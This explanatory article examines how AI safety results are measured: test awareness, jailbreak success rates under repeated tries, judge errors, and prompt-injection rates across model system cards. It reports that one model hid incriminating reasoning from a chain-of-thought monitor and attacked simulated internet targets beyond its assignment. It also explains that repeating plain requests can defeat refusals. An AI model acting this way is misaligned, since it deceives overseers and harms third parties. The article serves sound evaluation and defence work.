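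### When a model suspects a test

Models may behave better when they detect a test. Replaying real conversations should make a test harder to recognise, and it did for ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

The coding simulation was less convincing. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions, showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so its expressed awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

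Astra may also have had suspicions that it didn't write down. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. This also affects the count of failures, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's detection rates for this test, but if, for illustration, it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 42% of Astra's, both models would have misbehaved about 81 times. Those rates are probably too low for obvious damage, since OpenAI found that a monitor can generally recognise highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning.

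OpenAI considers another check more informative about whether a model can tell it is being tested. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol the original and simulated versions of a task and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, but Astra might notice clues that Sol misses.

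### Rare failures that an average can hide

A low failure rate is most reassuring when each failure does little harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed OpenAI's greater attention to ordinary use, reasoning that a jailbreak that produces hateful statements matters little if such statements are rare in practice. That makes sense for hateful statements, but one set of working instructions for a biological weapon could cause enormous harm.

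An average that gives every kind of failure the same weight can fall while the most dangerous failures become more common. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by publishing separate rates for each category and grading the severity of misbehaviour in coding tasks.

Separate rates don't help if the sample contains no examples of the failure. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If ChatGPT's users send 18 billion messages a week, a failure at that rate would happen 90,000 times a week. A failure in one of every 10 million messages would happen 1,800 times a week, but a random sample of a million messages would have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

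An average also doesn't show the situations in which a model is much more likely to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went beyond its assignment and attacked simulated targets on the internet, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so it might act differently in a real one. Even so, a reader could not have predicted the 12% from the rate of 0.063% on everyday coding tasks.

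Developers therefore need hard tests to learn what a model does in dangerous situations, and samples of ordinary use to learn how common failures are. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by replaying extra conversations of the kinds most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. If a type of request made up 0.01% of traffic and the model failed on 2% of those requests, those failures would add 0.2 per 100,000 replies to the overall rate. A random sample of a million replies would contain only about two such failures, but a developer could measure the 2% failure rate reliably by replaying several thousand of these requests.

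This still depends on people having made similar requests before. When a new model can do something no earlier model could, old conversations may contain no requests that would reveal the danger, so testers have to invent them.

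## Jailbreak studies: one try or hundreds

An attack success rate usually counts goals achieved, such as getting a model to write a phishing email. A jailbreak study may make one attempt at each goal or hundreds, so the rate depends on how the researchers combine the attempts.

Suppose testers try five times to achieve each of 10 harmful goals. They achieve one goal on all five tries, three goals once each, and the other six never. One of the three single successes comes on the first try.

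| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 8 ÷ 50 | 16% |
| Goals achieved on the first try | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Goals achieved at least once | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Goals achieved every time | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |

Many studies count a goal as achieved if at least one try succeeds, which fits the case of an attacker who needs a harmful answer only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal only if every try succeeds, to measure whether an attack works reliably. Extra tries can never lower the first rate or raise the second.

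### 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch in a 2023 study that compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The 2023 study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival called GCG, and concluded that its own was more effective.

Their method collects eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings. A scoring program picks the most promising of the 392, and a judge decides whether it is harmful. For GCG, a program spent 500 steps refining text to add to the request, and the model then gave a single response. The 89% is therefore close to the share of goals achieved at least once in 392 tries, while the 31% is the share achieved in one try.

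If every request were equally vulnerable, a method with about a 0.56% chance of success per try would reach an 89% success rate in 392 tries. Readers therefore can't tell from the two published rates which method is more likely to succeed on a single try.

Counting all 392 responses is defensible, because a real attacker can keep asking. GCG also needs a lot of computation before it produces its one response, so giving both methods the same number of responses wouldn't equalize the computation they use. But the 31% doesn't measure what GCG could have achieved with more chances. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 pieces of text that GCG's search produced along the way.

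### What repetition does on its own

To see how much repetition had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 requests, collecting 49 responses to each under every setting. On Llama 2 13B, the one-try success rate stayed near 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only when the responses were most random. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the responses became more random, so the settings mattered mainly because they made repeated responses differ. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the one-try rate rose more clearly, so the settings had some effect even without repetition.

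The team then took 160 requests from another study, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods, and sent each one, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the model set to give very random responses. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model and most of the others less than 60%, with about 50 tries each. That study compared the jailbreaks with a single try of the plain request, which succeeded 31% of the time. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but many elaborate methods may do no better than repeating the plain request.

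Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at a default randomness setting. They tried 50 plainly harmful requests on Llama 2 7B, including requests for guides to identity theft and fraud. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, an AI judge counted half of the requests as successes, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. This is better evidence that repetition alone can defeat a refusal than the 83% figure, because the setting was a default and the requests were clearly harmful.

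Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The arithmetic of repeated tries still applies to any model whose responses vary.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of tries. On Vicuna, another old open model, a method that rewords requests beat one that uses fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%. The rewording method could generate up to 25 responses per goal, while the fictional-scenario method had only one. When both had at most five, the fictional-scenario method won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not fully explain the reversal.

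### Why the average rate isn't enough

Some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent try, the expected share of n requests that succeed at least once in k tries is

1 − (1/n) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) gives an equivalent formula based on the chance that each response is safe. The result depends on both the average vulnerability and how vulnerability is distributed across the requests.

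In a hypothetical test, a model receives 20 easy requests and 80 hard ones. Under a "steady" setting, each try has a 96% chance of success on an easy request and a 1% chance on a hard one. Under a "varied" setting, those chances are 60% and 10%. The average success rate per try is 20% under both settings.

| Tries per request | Steady setting | Varied setting | If every request had a 20% chance |
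|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 28% | 72% | 89% |
| 50 | 52% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The easy requests succeed early under both settings, so any difference between the settings over many tries comes from the hard ones. In their rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues found that as responses became more random, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but fewer requests had almost no chance of succeeding.

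Uneven vulnerability can also change which attack looks best. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues tested two attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with 159 harmful requests. One did better on a single try, but the other had overtaken it by 15 tries and led by about 93% to 75% after 1,000.

Making 1,000 tries at every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to predict the result from 100. They assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for describing probabilities. From the test results they estimate a number, α, which is smaller when more requests have almost no chance of succeeding. Their main prediction is

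rate after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 90% should have succeeded after 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions for 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, was off by 12.0 points because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. The more accurate predictions apply only to the kinds of requests, attacks, models and judges that the researchers tested.

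### Trying every version of an attack

Attackers can also change the attack between tries. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested one jailbreak method in nine versions and another in 36, using the same 100 harmful requests. They compared the success rate of the best version with the share of requests that succeeded with at least one version.

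| Method and model | Average version | Best version | At least one version | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method, Mistral-7B | 40% | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| First method, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| Second method, Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| Second method, Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
| Second method, Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

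The second method's 17% score on Llama-3.1-8B understates how often an attacker who tries all 36 versions would succeed, but it greatly overstates how well a typical version works.

The gaps probably come partly from repetition, because testing 36 versions also means making 36 tries. If responses vary, trying the best version 36 times would also succeed on some requests that it missed the first time. Researchers could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of using different versions by giving the best version as many tries as all the versions together.

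Maple and colleagues propose reporting the gap between the best version's success rate and the average, divided by the best version's rate. For the second method on Mistral-7B, that is (81 − 15.9) ÷ 81, or 0.80. A score of 0 would mean that every version worked equally well. But the score also depends on a choice of denominator, because researchers decide which versions to include in the average. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 versions never succeeded. Without them, the average would be 27% and the score would fall to 0.66, though the attack would be just as dangerous.

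### Test requests that aren't harmful

The 160 requests behind the 83% result include some that a model could properly answer, such as the one about adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 10 requests on political activities, which the original researchers had written to test developers' usage policies. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy at the time, complying with two would be clearly acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the 10 asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign scripts, without giving the details it would need.

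The original paper reported success rates of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Because so few of the requests clearly violated the ban, that result is poor evidence that jailbreaks defeated it.

Harmless requests can also set a minimum success rate. If 48 of the 160 requests were harmless and the model answered all of them, the success rate would be 30% even if the model refused every harmful request. A success rate of 83% would then mean that the model complied with about 85 of the 112 harmful requests, or 76%.

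Comparisons between subjects can mislead for a similar reason. If a test contains mild requests about adult content and extreme ones about hate speech, a model may appear worse at handling adult content only because answering the mild requests was more justified.

### Mistakes by the judge

Even with clearly harmful requests, the measured rate depends on the judge. For one try per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

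expected attack success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

With a at 0.5, the formula gives the 60% and 46% of the two equally safe systems mentioned earlier.

| System | TPR | FPR | Measured rate | Judge's accuracy |
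|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 30% | 90% × 0.5 + 30% × 0.5 = 60% | 80% |
| Second | 76% | 16% | 76% × 0.5 + 16% × 0.5 = 46% | 80% |

The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so publishing it wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers would need to publish both of the judge's error rates for each model and each attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real test in which changing the judge changed which of two Anthropic models looked safer. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With an AI judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

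Repeated tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if every attempt failed, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would still report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 independent tries at each. These mistakes make repeated tries look more effective than they are.

Their main experiment, which covered eight jailbreak methods and three models, shows how much judges can disagree. A method based on translation had a success rate of 96.0% according to a judge that only looked for standard refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to an AI judge with detailed instructions. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from Vicuna, they found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. In the test that repeated plain requests 100 times, the success rate was 100% according to the phrase-matching judge and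 50% according to the AI judge.

Success rates can vary even when an AI judge scores the responses, because different models can apply the same instructions differently. When Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) changed only the judge model in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, the success rate for one attack ranged from 6% to 88%.

One proposed method shows an AI model only the response and asks it to work out what request the response would answer. The model then decides whether this reconstructed request, a similar decoy, or neither matches the real one. For the same attack, this reduced the range from 82 points to 12. The method tends to miss real successes when a response contains too little information, so it is more likely to understate the success rate than to overstate it.

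### How accurate the judges are

Two studies from 2026 give very different pictures of how well automated judges work. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. One set had 330 responses, of which people had labelled 73, or 22.1%, as real successes. Mu's percentages imply these counts for three of the judges:

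| Judge | Real successes recognised | Failures wrongly counted as successes | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongReject | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |

All three would give nearly the right rate, but partly because their false successes and missed successes offset each other. More than a third of the successes JailbreakBench counted were false, but it also missed 18 real ones, so its rate was only 3.7 percentage points too high.

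JADES had the best results on both sets. Its developers created one of them, which could have favoured it, but a rival judge's developers created the other.

Errors don't cancel out in the same way when one success in many tries is enough to count a goal as achieved. JADES wrongly marked 3.9% of the failures in this set as successes. If these errors were independent, it would report a false success on 86% of goals after 50 failed tries at each. The real figure would probably be much lower, because the set leaves out refusals, which are easier to judge, and errors on similar responses tend to occur together. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for single responses may be unsuitable for a test with many tries.

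*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models and found that automated judges did only slightly better than chance. One of those judges, the HarmBench classifier, was 88% accurate on the larger set in Mu's comparison. In the 2026 study, its accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

The choice of responses probably explains much of the difference. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, this sample will contain many responses that they all misclassify. An accuracy near 50% is therefore more relevant to attacks that make thousands of tries and stop at the first response the judge flags. It doesn't describe how judges perform on all responses, most of which are easy refusals.

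In one comparison, researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. The attack that had scored highest fell to last place. It can make up to 10,000 tries per goal, so it had many chances to find a response that the judge would wrongly flag.

That correction can go too far when a goal has several flagged responses. If precision is 20% and the judge's mistakes are independent, one flagged response has a 20% chance of being a real success, but five have a 67% chance of including at least one. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. People could read them until they found a real success, which would take far less work than labelling every failed attempt.

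## Prompt injection: per attempt, per scenario, within fifteen tries

In a jailbreak, the person using a model tries to make it misbehave. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works for its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to read their email and draft replies. One email might contain white text on a white background that tells the agent to forward confidential messages to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards them.

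OpenAI published two main results for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection. On OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, a failure rate of 0.21%. On a test from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, the attack success rate was 8.5%, about 40 times as high.

### How much of the gap comes from extra tries

The 0.21% is a share of queries, so each attack on Astra counts once. The 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario, averaged across scenarios. A scenario is a task with a place for the attacker's text and a particular harmful goal, such as making a payment or deleting data. The two tests also use different attacks, so the difference in denominators is not the only cause of the gap.

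Suppose Astra also failed on 0.21% of single tries in Gray Swan's test. If the tries were independent and every scenario equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one failure in 15 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.0021)^15, or 3.1%. Uneven vulnerability would lower that chance, so the extra tries can't explain the whole gap. To reach 8.5% within 15 tries, Astra's single-try failure rate in Gray Swan's test must be at least about 0.59%.

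| Test | Unit | Astra's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | One query | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's | One try | At least 0.59% (calculated) |
| Gray Swan's | Within 15 tries | 8.5% |

On these assumptions, the change of test multiplies the rate by at least 2.8, and the extra tries multiply it by at most 14.

One likely reason for the first effect is that OpenAI's own test resembles Astra's training. The company generates the attacks with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and it also trains Astra to resist GPT-Red. Resistance on this test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that failures fell 18-fold. On Gray Swan's test, the rate within 15 tries fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%. (The rate within 15 tries would probably fall less than the rate per try anyway, because repeated successes in the same scenario count only once.)

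If the 96.23% was Sol's score, Sol failed on 3.77% of OpenAI's queries. It also failed on 3.1% of single tries at an earlier set of Gray Swan's attacks, according to figures Anthropic published, so the two tests would have been about equally hard for it. OpenAI's test was easier for Astra than Gray Swan's, so the 0.21% is probably a poor guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

OpenAI also reported 99.99% resistance to direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions of the developer who set up the agent. That figure doesn't cover hidden text in an email.

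### Where Gray Swan's attacks come from

Gray Swan collects attacks by holding competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents used software tools, wrote code, or operated a computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

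Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's 8.5% matches Astra's, but it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. If Gemini were equally vulnerable in every scenario, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 74% of the time.

The competition's overall rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. An attack that worked but was never submitted counts as a failure in the 3.2% rate.

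The numerator is also strict, because in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply. An agent that sent the attacker money and then told its user about the payment would normally have counted as resisting the attack. This rule makes sense for studying attacks that users won't notice, but the resulting rate understates how often agents did something harmful.

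Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew which action the agent had to take. But the strict numerator and the limits of the participants' skill both lower the rate, so a better attacker could exceed that bound. Dziemian and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that the results don't measure how often attacks happen in real life.

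For its first reusable test, Gray Swan took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. The versions in the 2026 system cards use later attacks that worked against several models. Like OpenAI's hard prompts, such a test favours models released after it. Anthropic noted that models targeted in a competition usually do worse on the resulting test, because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore stopped publishing scores for those models in September 2026.

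Gray Swan also gives each developer the attacks that participants used against its models so that it can fix the weaknesses. This could give the developer's next models a further advantage on the test.

### Three rates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 included results for several rival models. The test used 1,130 of Gray Swan's attacks across 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on 3.1% of single tries and in 20.0% of scenarios within 15 tries.

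If every scenario had a 3.1% chance on each independent try, the rate within 15 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.031)^15, or about 38%. The measured rate is much lower, most likely because Sol is more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others, as with jailbreaks. For example, if attacks had a 14.5% chance of succeeding on each try in 6 of the 28 scenarios and never succeeded in the other 22, the average for one try would still be 3.1%, but the rate within 15 tries would be 19.4%.

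For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% on one try and 2.0% within 15. Anthropic pointed out that a single try against Sol succeeded more often than 15 tries against Opus 5. This comparison mixes units, which puts Anthropic's own model at a disadvantage because attackers get more tries against it. Sol's rate was about 16 times Opus 5's on one try and 10 times within 15.

Two months later, OpenAI reported a rate of 27.0% for Sol within 15 tries, compared with the earlier 20.0%. Its test used 1,810 attacks from the first two quarters of 2026, while Anthropic's July version used only first-quarter attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, used a nearly identical set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Opus 5's rate also rose, from 2.0% to 4.8%.

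We can estimate how hard the nine extra scenarios would have to be to produce these increases if we assume that OpenAI used the same 37 scenarios as Anthropic and that results in the original 28 stayed the same.

| Model | Original 28 scenarios | Larger set | Implied rate in the nine new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | about 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | about 14% |

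Harder scenarios could therefore explain the whole difference for Sol, but the setup may also have changed. Anthropic's July results for other companies' models came from those companies' public services, which may or may not have had extra safeguards. OpenAI said that Astra had safeguards enabled in its test but didn't specify Sol's configuration. By September, Anthropic had changed the setup for Opus 5 so that some requests went to an older model.

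Fable 5.1 is probably more resistant than Astra to these particular attacks. Astra's rate was 8.5%, while Anthropic reported 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The larger sets are so similar that six extra attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, and Fable 5.1 had no safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection. But the two companies tested different configurations, so the exact ratio means little.

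### Anthropic's figures from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic has published prompt injection rates for a series of models, often both per attempt and per scenario. The table gives a selection. All the Claude results are with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts, except the Opus 4.5 result, where Anthropic didn't specify the setting.

| Model | Type of work | Attacker | Safeguards against injection | One try, or share of attempts | Share of scenarios, within how many tries |
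|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Anthropic's automated attacker | On | 1.4% | Not published (100) |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Shade | Off | 0% | 0% (200) |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Stronger Shade | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Stronger Shade | On | 9.7% | 57.1% (200) |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Professional testers' attacks | Off | 31.5% | 62.8% (10) |
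| Opus 4.8 | Browser | Professional testers' attacks | On | 0.08% | 0.8% (10) |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Professional testers' attacks | Off | 3.70% | 8.5% (10) |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Professional testers' attacks | On | 0% | 0% (10) |
| Opus 5 | Mixed | Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks | Off | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |
| Fable 5.1 | Mixed | Gray Swan's 1,804 attacks | Off | 0.1% | 1.0% (15) |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | New, stronger Shade | Off | 56.87% | 95% (200) |
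| Fable 5.1 | Coding | New, stronger Shade | On | 12.80% | 90% (200) |

Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker. Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it reported that 1.4% of the attacks the model encountered in a browser succeeded with new safeguards on, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. It warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The attacker had 100 tries in each environment, but Anthropic didn't publish the share of environments in which at least one try worked. With the safeguards on, that share would be about 76% if all environments were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent. It could be as low as 1.4% if every try worked in a few environments and none worked in the rest.

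Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, gave rates both per attempt and per scenario. It also retested Opus 4.5 on a larger and more varied set of browser scenarios. With the safeguards Anthropic had introduced alongside Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded on 0.21% of attempts, down from 1.4% in the earlier test. Much of this apparent sevenfold improvement must come from the new test conditions, because the model and the safeguards were the same.

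Anthropic next made the test harder. It replaced its 389 browser scenarios with 129 that it had selected to make sure the agent always saw the attack, and it used attacks from professional testers. On the old version, attacks on Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded on 0.29% of attempts. On the new version, the rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards was 31.5%, more than 100 times as high. Neither card gives results for one model on both versions, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the test and how much, if any, from the model.

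The contrast between coding and graphical interfaces in the February card has a similar problem, because the two were tested with different attacks. Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for the graphical interface because the previous one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The previous attacker also had a 0% success rate there against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 always failed in a coding environment, but that moving "that same attack" to a graphical interface raised the success rate to 78.6%. Graphical interfaces may still be riskier, but the 78.6% doesn't measure how much.

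### When attempts and scenarios disagree

In Fable 5.1's coding results, at the bottom of the table, the apparent effect of Anthropic's safeguards depends on the denominator. The safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without them.

Which figure is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who puts hidden text on a popular web page gets one try at each agent that reads it. If 1,000 agents read it and the test's average rates applied, the safeguards would reduce the number hijacked from about 569 to 128. The real numbers could be very different, since a single piece of text may work nearly every time or never. Someone who wants to steal from one company, and can send its agent 200 different emails, cares about the rate within 200 tries. The safeguards would make this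 attacker do more work but would rarely prevent eventual success.

Comparing the per-attempt and per-scenario rates also shows how concentrated a weakness is. In Anthropic's July test of agents using a graphical interface, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of them were in a single scenario out of 14, where roughly 7.5% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic could therefore learn more by examining that scenario than by trying to lower the average.

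Opus 4.6 had the opposite pattern, with a weakness that was widespread across scenarios. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable at 17.8% per try, at least one of 200 independent tries would almost certainly succeed in each. The measured 78.6% corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios, so all 200 tries failed in the other three.

Success rates per attempt and per scenario can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4.8 in the graphical interface, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. In September, two attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, so Fable 5.1 looks safer by attempts and Opus 5 looks safer by scenarios. With so few successes, neither ranking is reliable, and Anthropic described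 the difference in attempts as indistinguishable from noise.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed test sends every model the same attacks, which makes models easy to compare. But a model can do well by resisting known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attacker studies what fails and changes its approach. Anthropic warned in its cards for Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

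Its own results show how much the attacker matters. In each row below, the model, type of work and number of tries are the same, and the safeguards against injection are off.

| Model and type of work | Attacker | One try, or share of attempts | Scenarios with a success within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, graphical interface | Original Shade | 0.29% | 7.14% |
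| Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, graphical interface | Stronger Shade | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 with extended thinking, coding | Earlier Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with extended thinking, coding | New, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

Each model's two rates in the table differ because the attackers were different, not because the model became less safe. A developer could have published only the lower rate for each model, and it would have been accurate for the weaker attacker. Anthropic published both rates and plans to use the stronger attackers from then on, which will make its future models look worse when compared with older results.

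Anthropic argues that even the weaker attackers have unrealistic advantages. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios used in the coding test, and the attacker gets 200 tries at each. A real attacker wouldn't normally know the details of the target's system, and repeated attempts increase the chance of getting caught. Anthropic calls the 90.93% a stress-test result and not a forecast, which is fair.

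But the attackers are also less adaptive than they sound. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. An attacker that could practise on the new model might do better. The browser attacks in the September card come from tests of Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them against newer models. So the results could overstate the risk from an ordinary criminal and understate the risk from a skilled one with time to study the current model.

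### What "with safeguards" means

Anthropic's main safeguards against prompt injection are probes, which inspect material before the agent acts on it and flag anything that looks like a hidden instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a second filter that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Testing without safeguards shows whether the model itself has improved, but the resulting rate may not apply to any real product. Claude Cowork, where Anthropic ran the browser tests, always uses probes, so its users never face the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. The 0.08% rate applies to users who have auto mode on, and the published browser results don't include a rate for probes alone.

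Safeguards can also fail by interrupting harmless work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in 3 of 389 scenarios, up from 1 with the previous version. That difference could easily be chance. But the new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic, which most users would probably notice far more.

In September, another kind of safeguard made the results harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 has filters to stop people misusing it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. When a filter blocks a request, an older model can answer instead, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave these filters on, so the results for "Fable 5.1" include answers from other models.

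On the earlier Shade coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Fable 5.1's published attack success rate of 9.26% therefore measures Opus 4.8 almost entirely. Opus 5's rate on the same test was 0.56% in July and 2.68% in September, when Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests.

The stronger Shade attacker produced a similar result. About 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to an older model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the overall success rate of 56.87% came entirely from attacks on Opus 4.8. Dividing that rate by 64% implies that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 89% of the time.

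Anthropic concluded that the older model explains almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and more resistant models on the earlier test. That is probably right, but the 2,826 requests are only the ones that the cybersecurity filter let through, so they aren't a fair sample of the attacks. The blocked ones may have been more dangerous. To measure Fable 5.1's own resistance, someone would have to send it every attack with the filter off.

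The combined rate is the relevant one for users, because they get whichever model answers. It shows that a safeguard against one kind of failure can increase another. The cybersecurity filter passed suspicious requests, including many of the injected instructions, to an older model, the one most likely to follow them. Anthropic said it was working on how the filters interact. The problem was specific to some kinds of work. On Gray Swan's fixed test, 23% of requests went to another model, but attacks succeeded at about the same rate, 0.06% when the older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

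Labels for a model's settings can be wrong as well. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" were run with thinking on. Opus 5's published rate without thinking in the graphical interface rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September, after the correction. The July tests also didn't pass requests to older models, so the correction may not explain all of the increase.

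### How much a zero can prove

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, this is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. For Fable 5.1, which had no successful attacks in 110 scenarios, the upper limit is about 2.7%.

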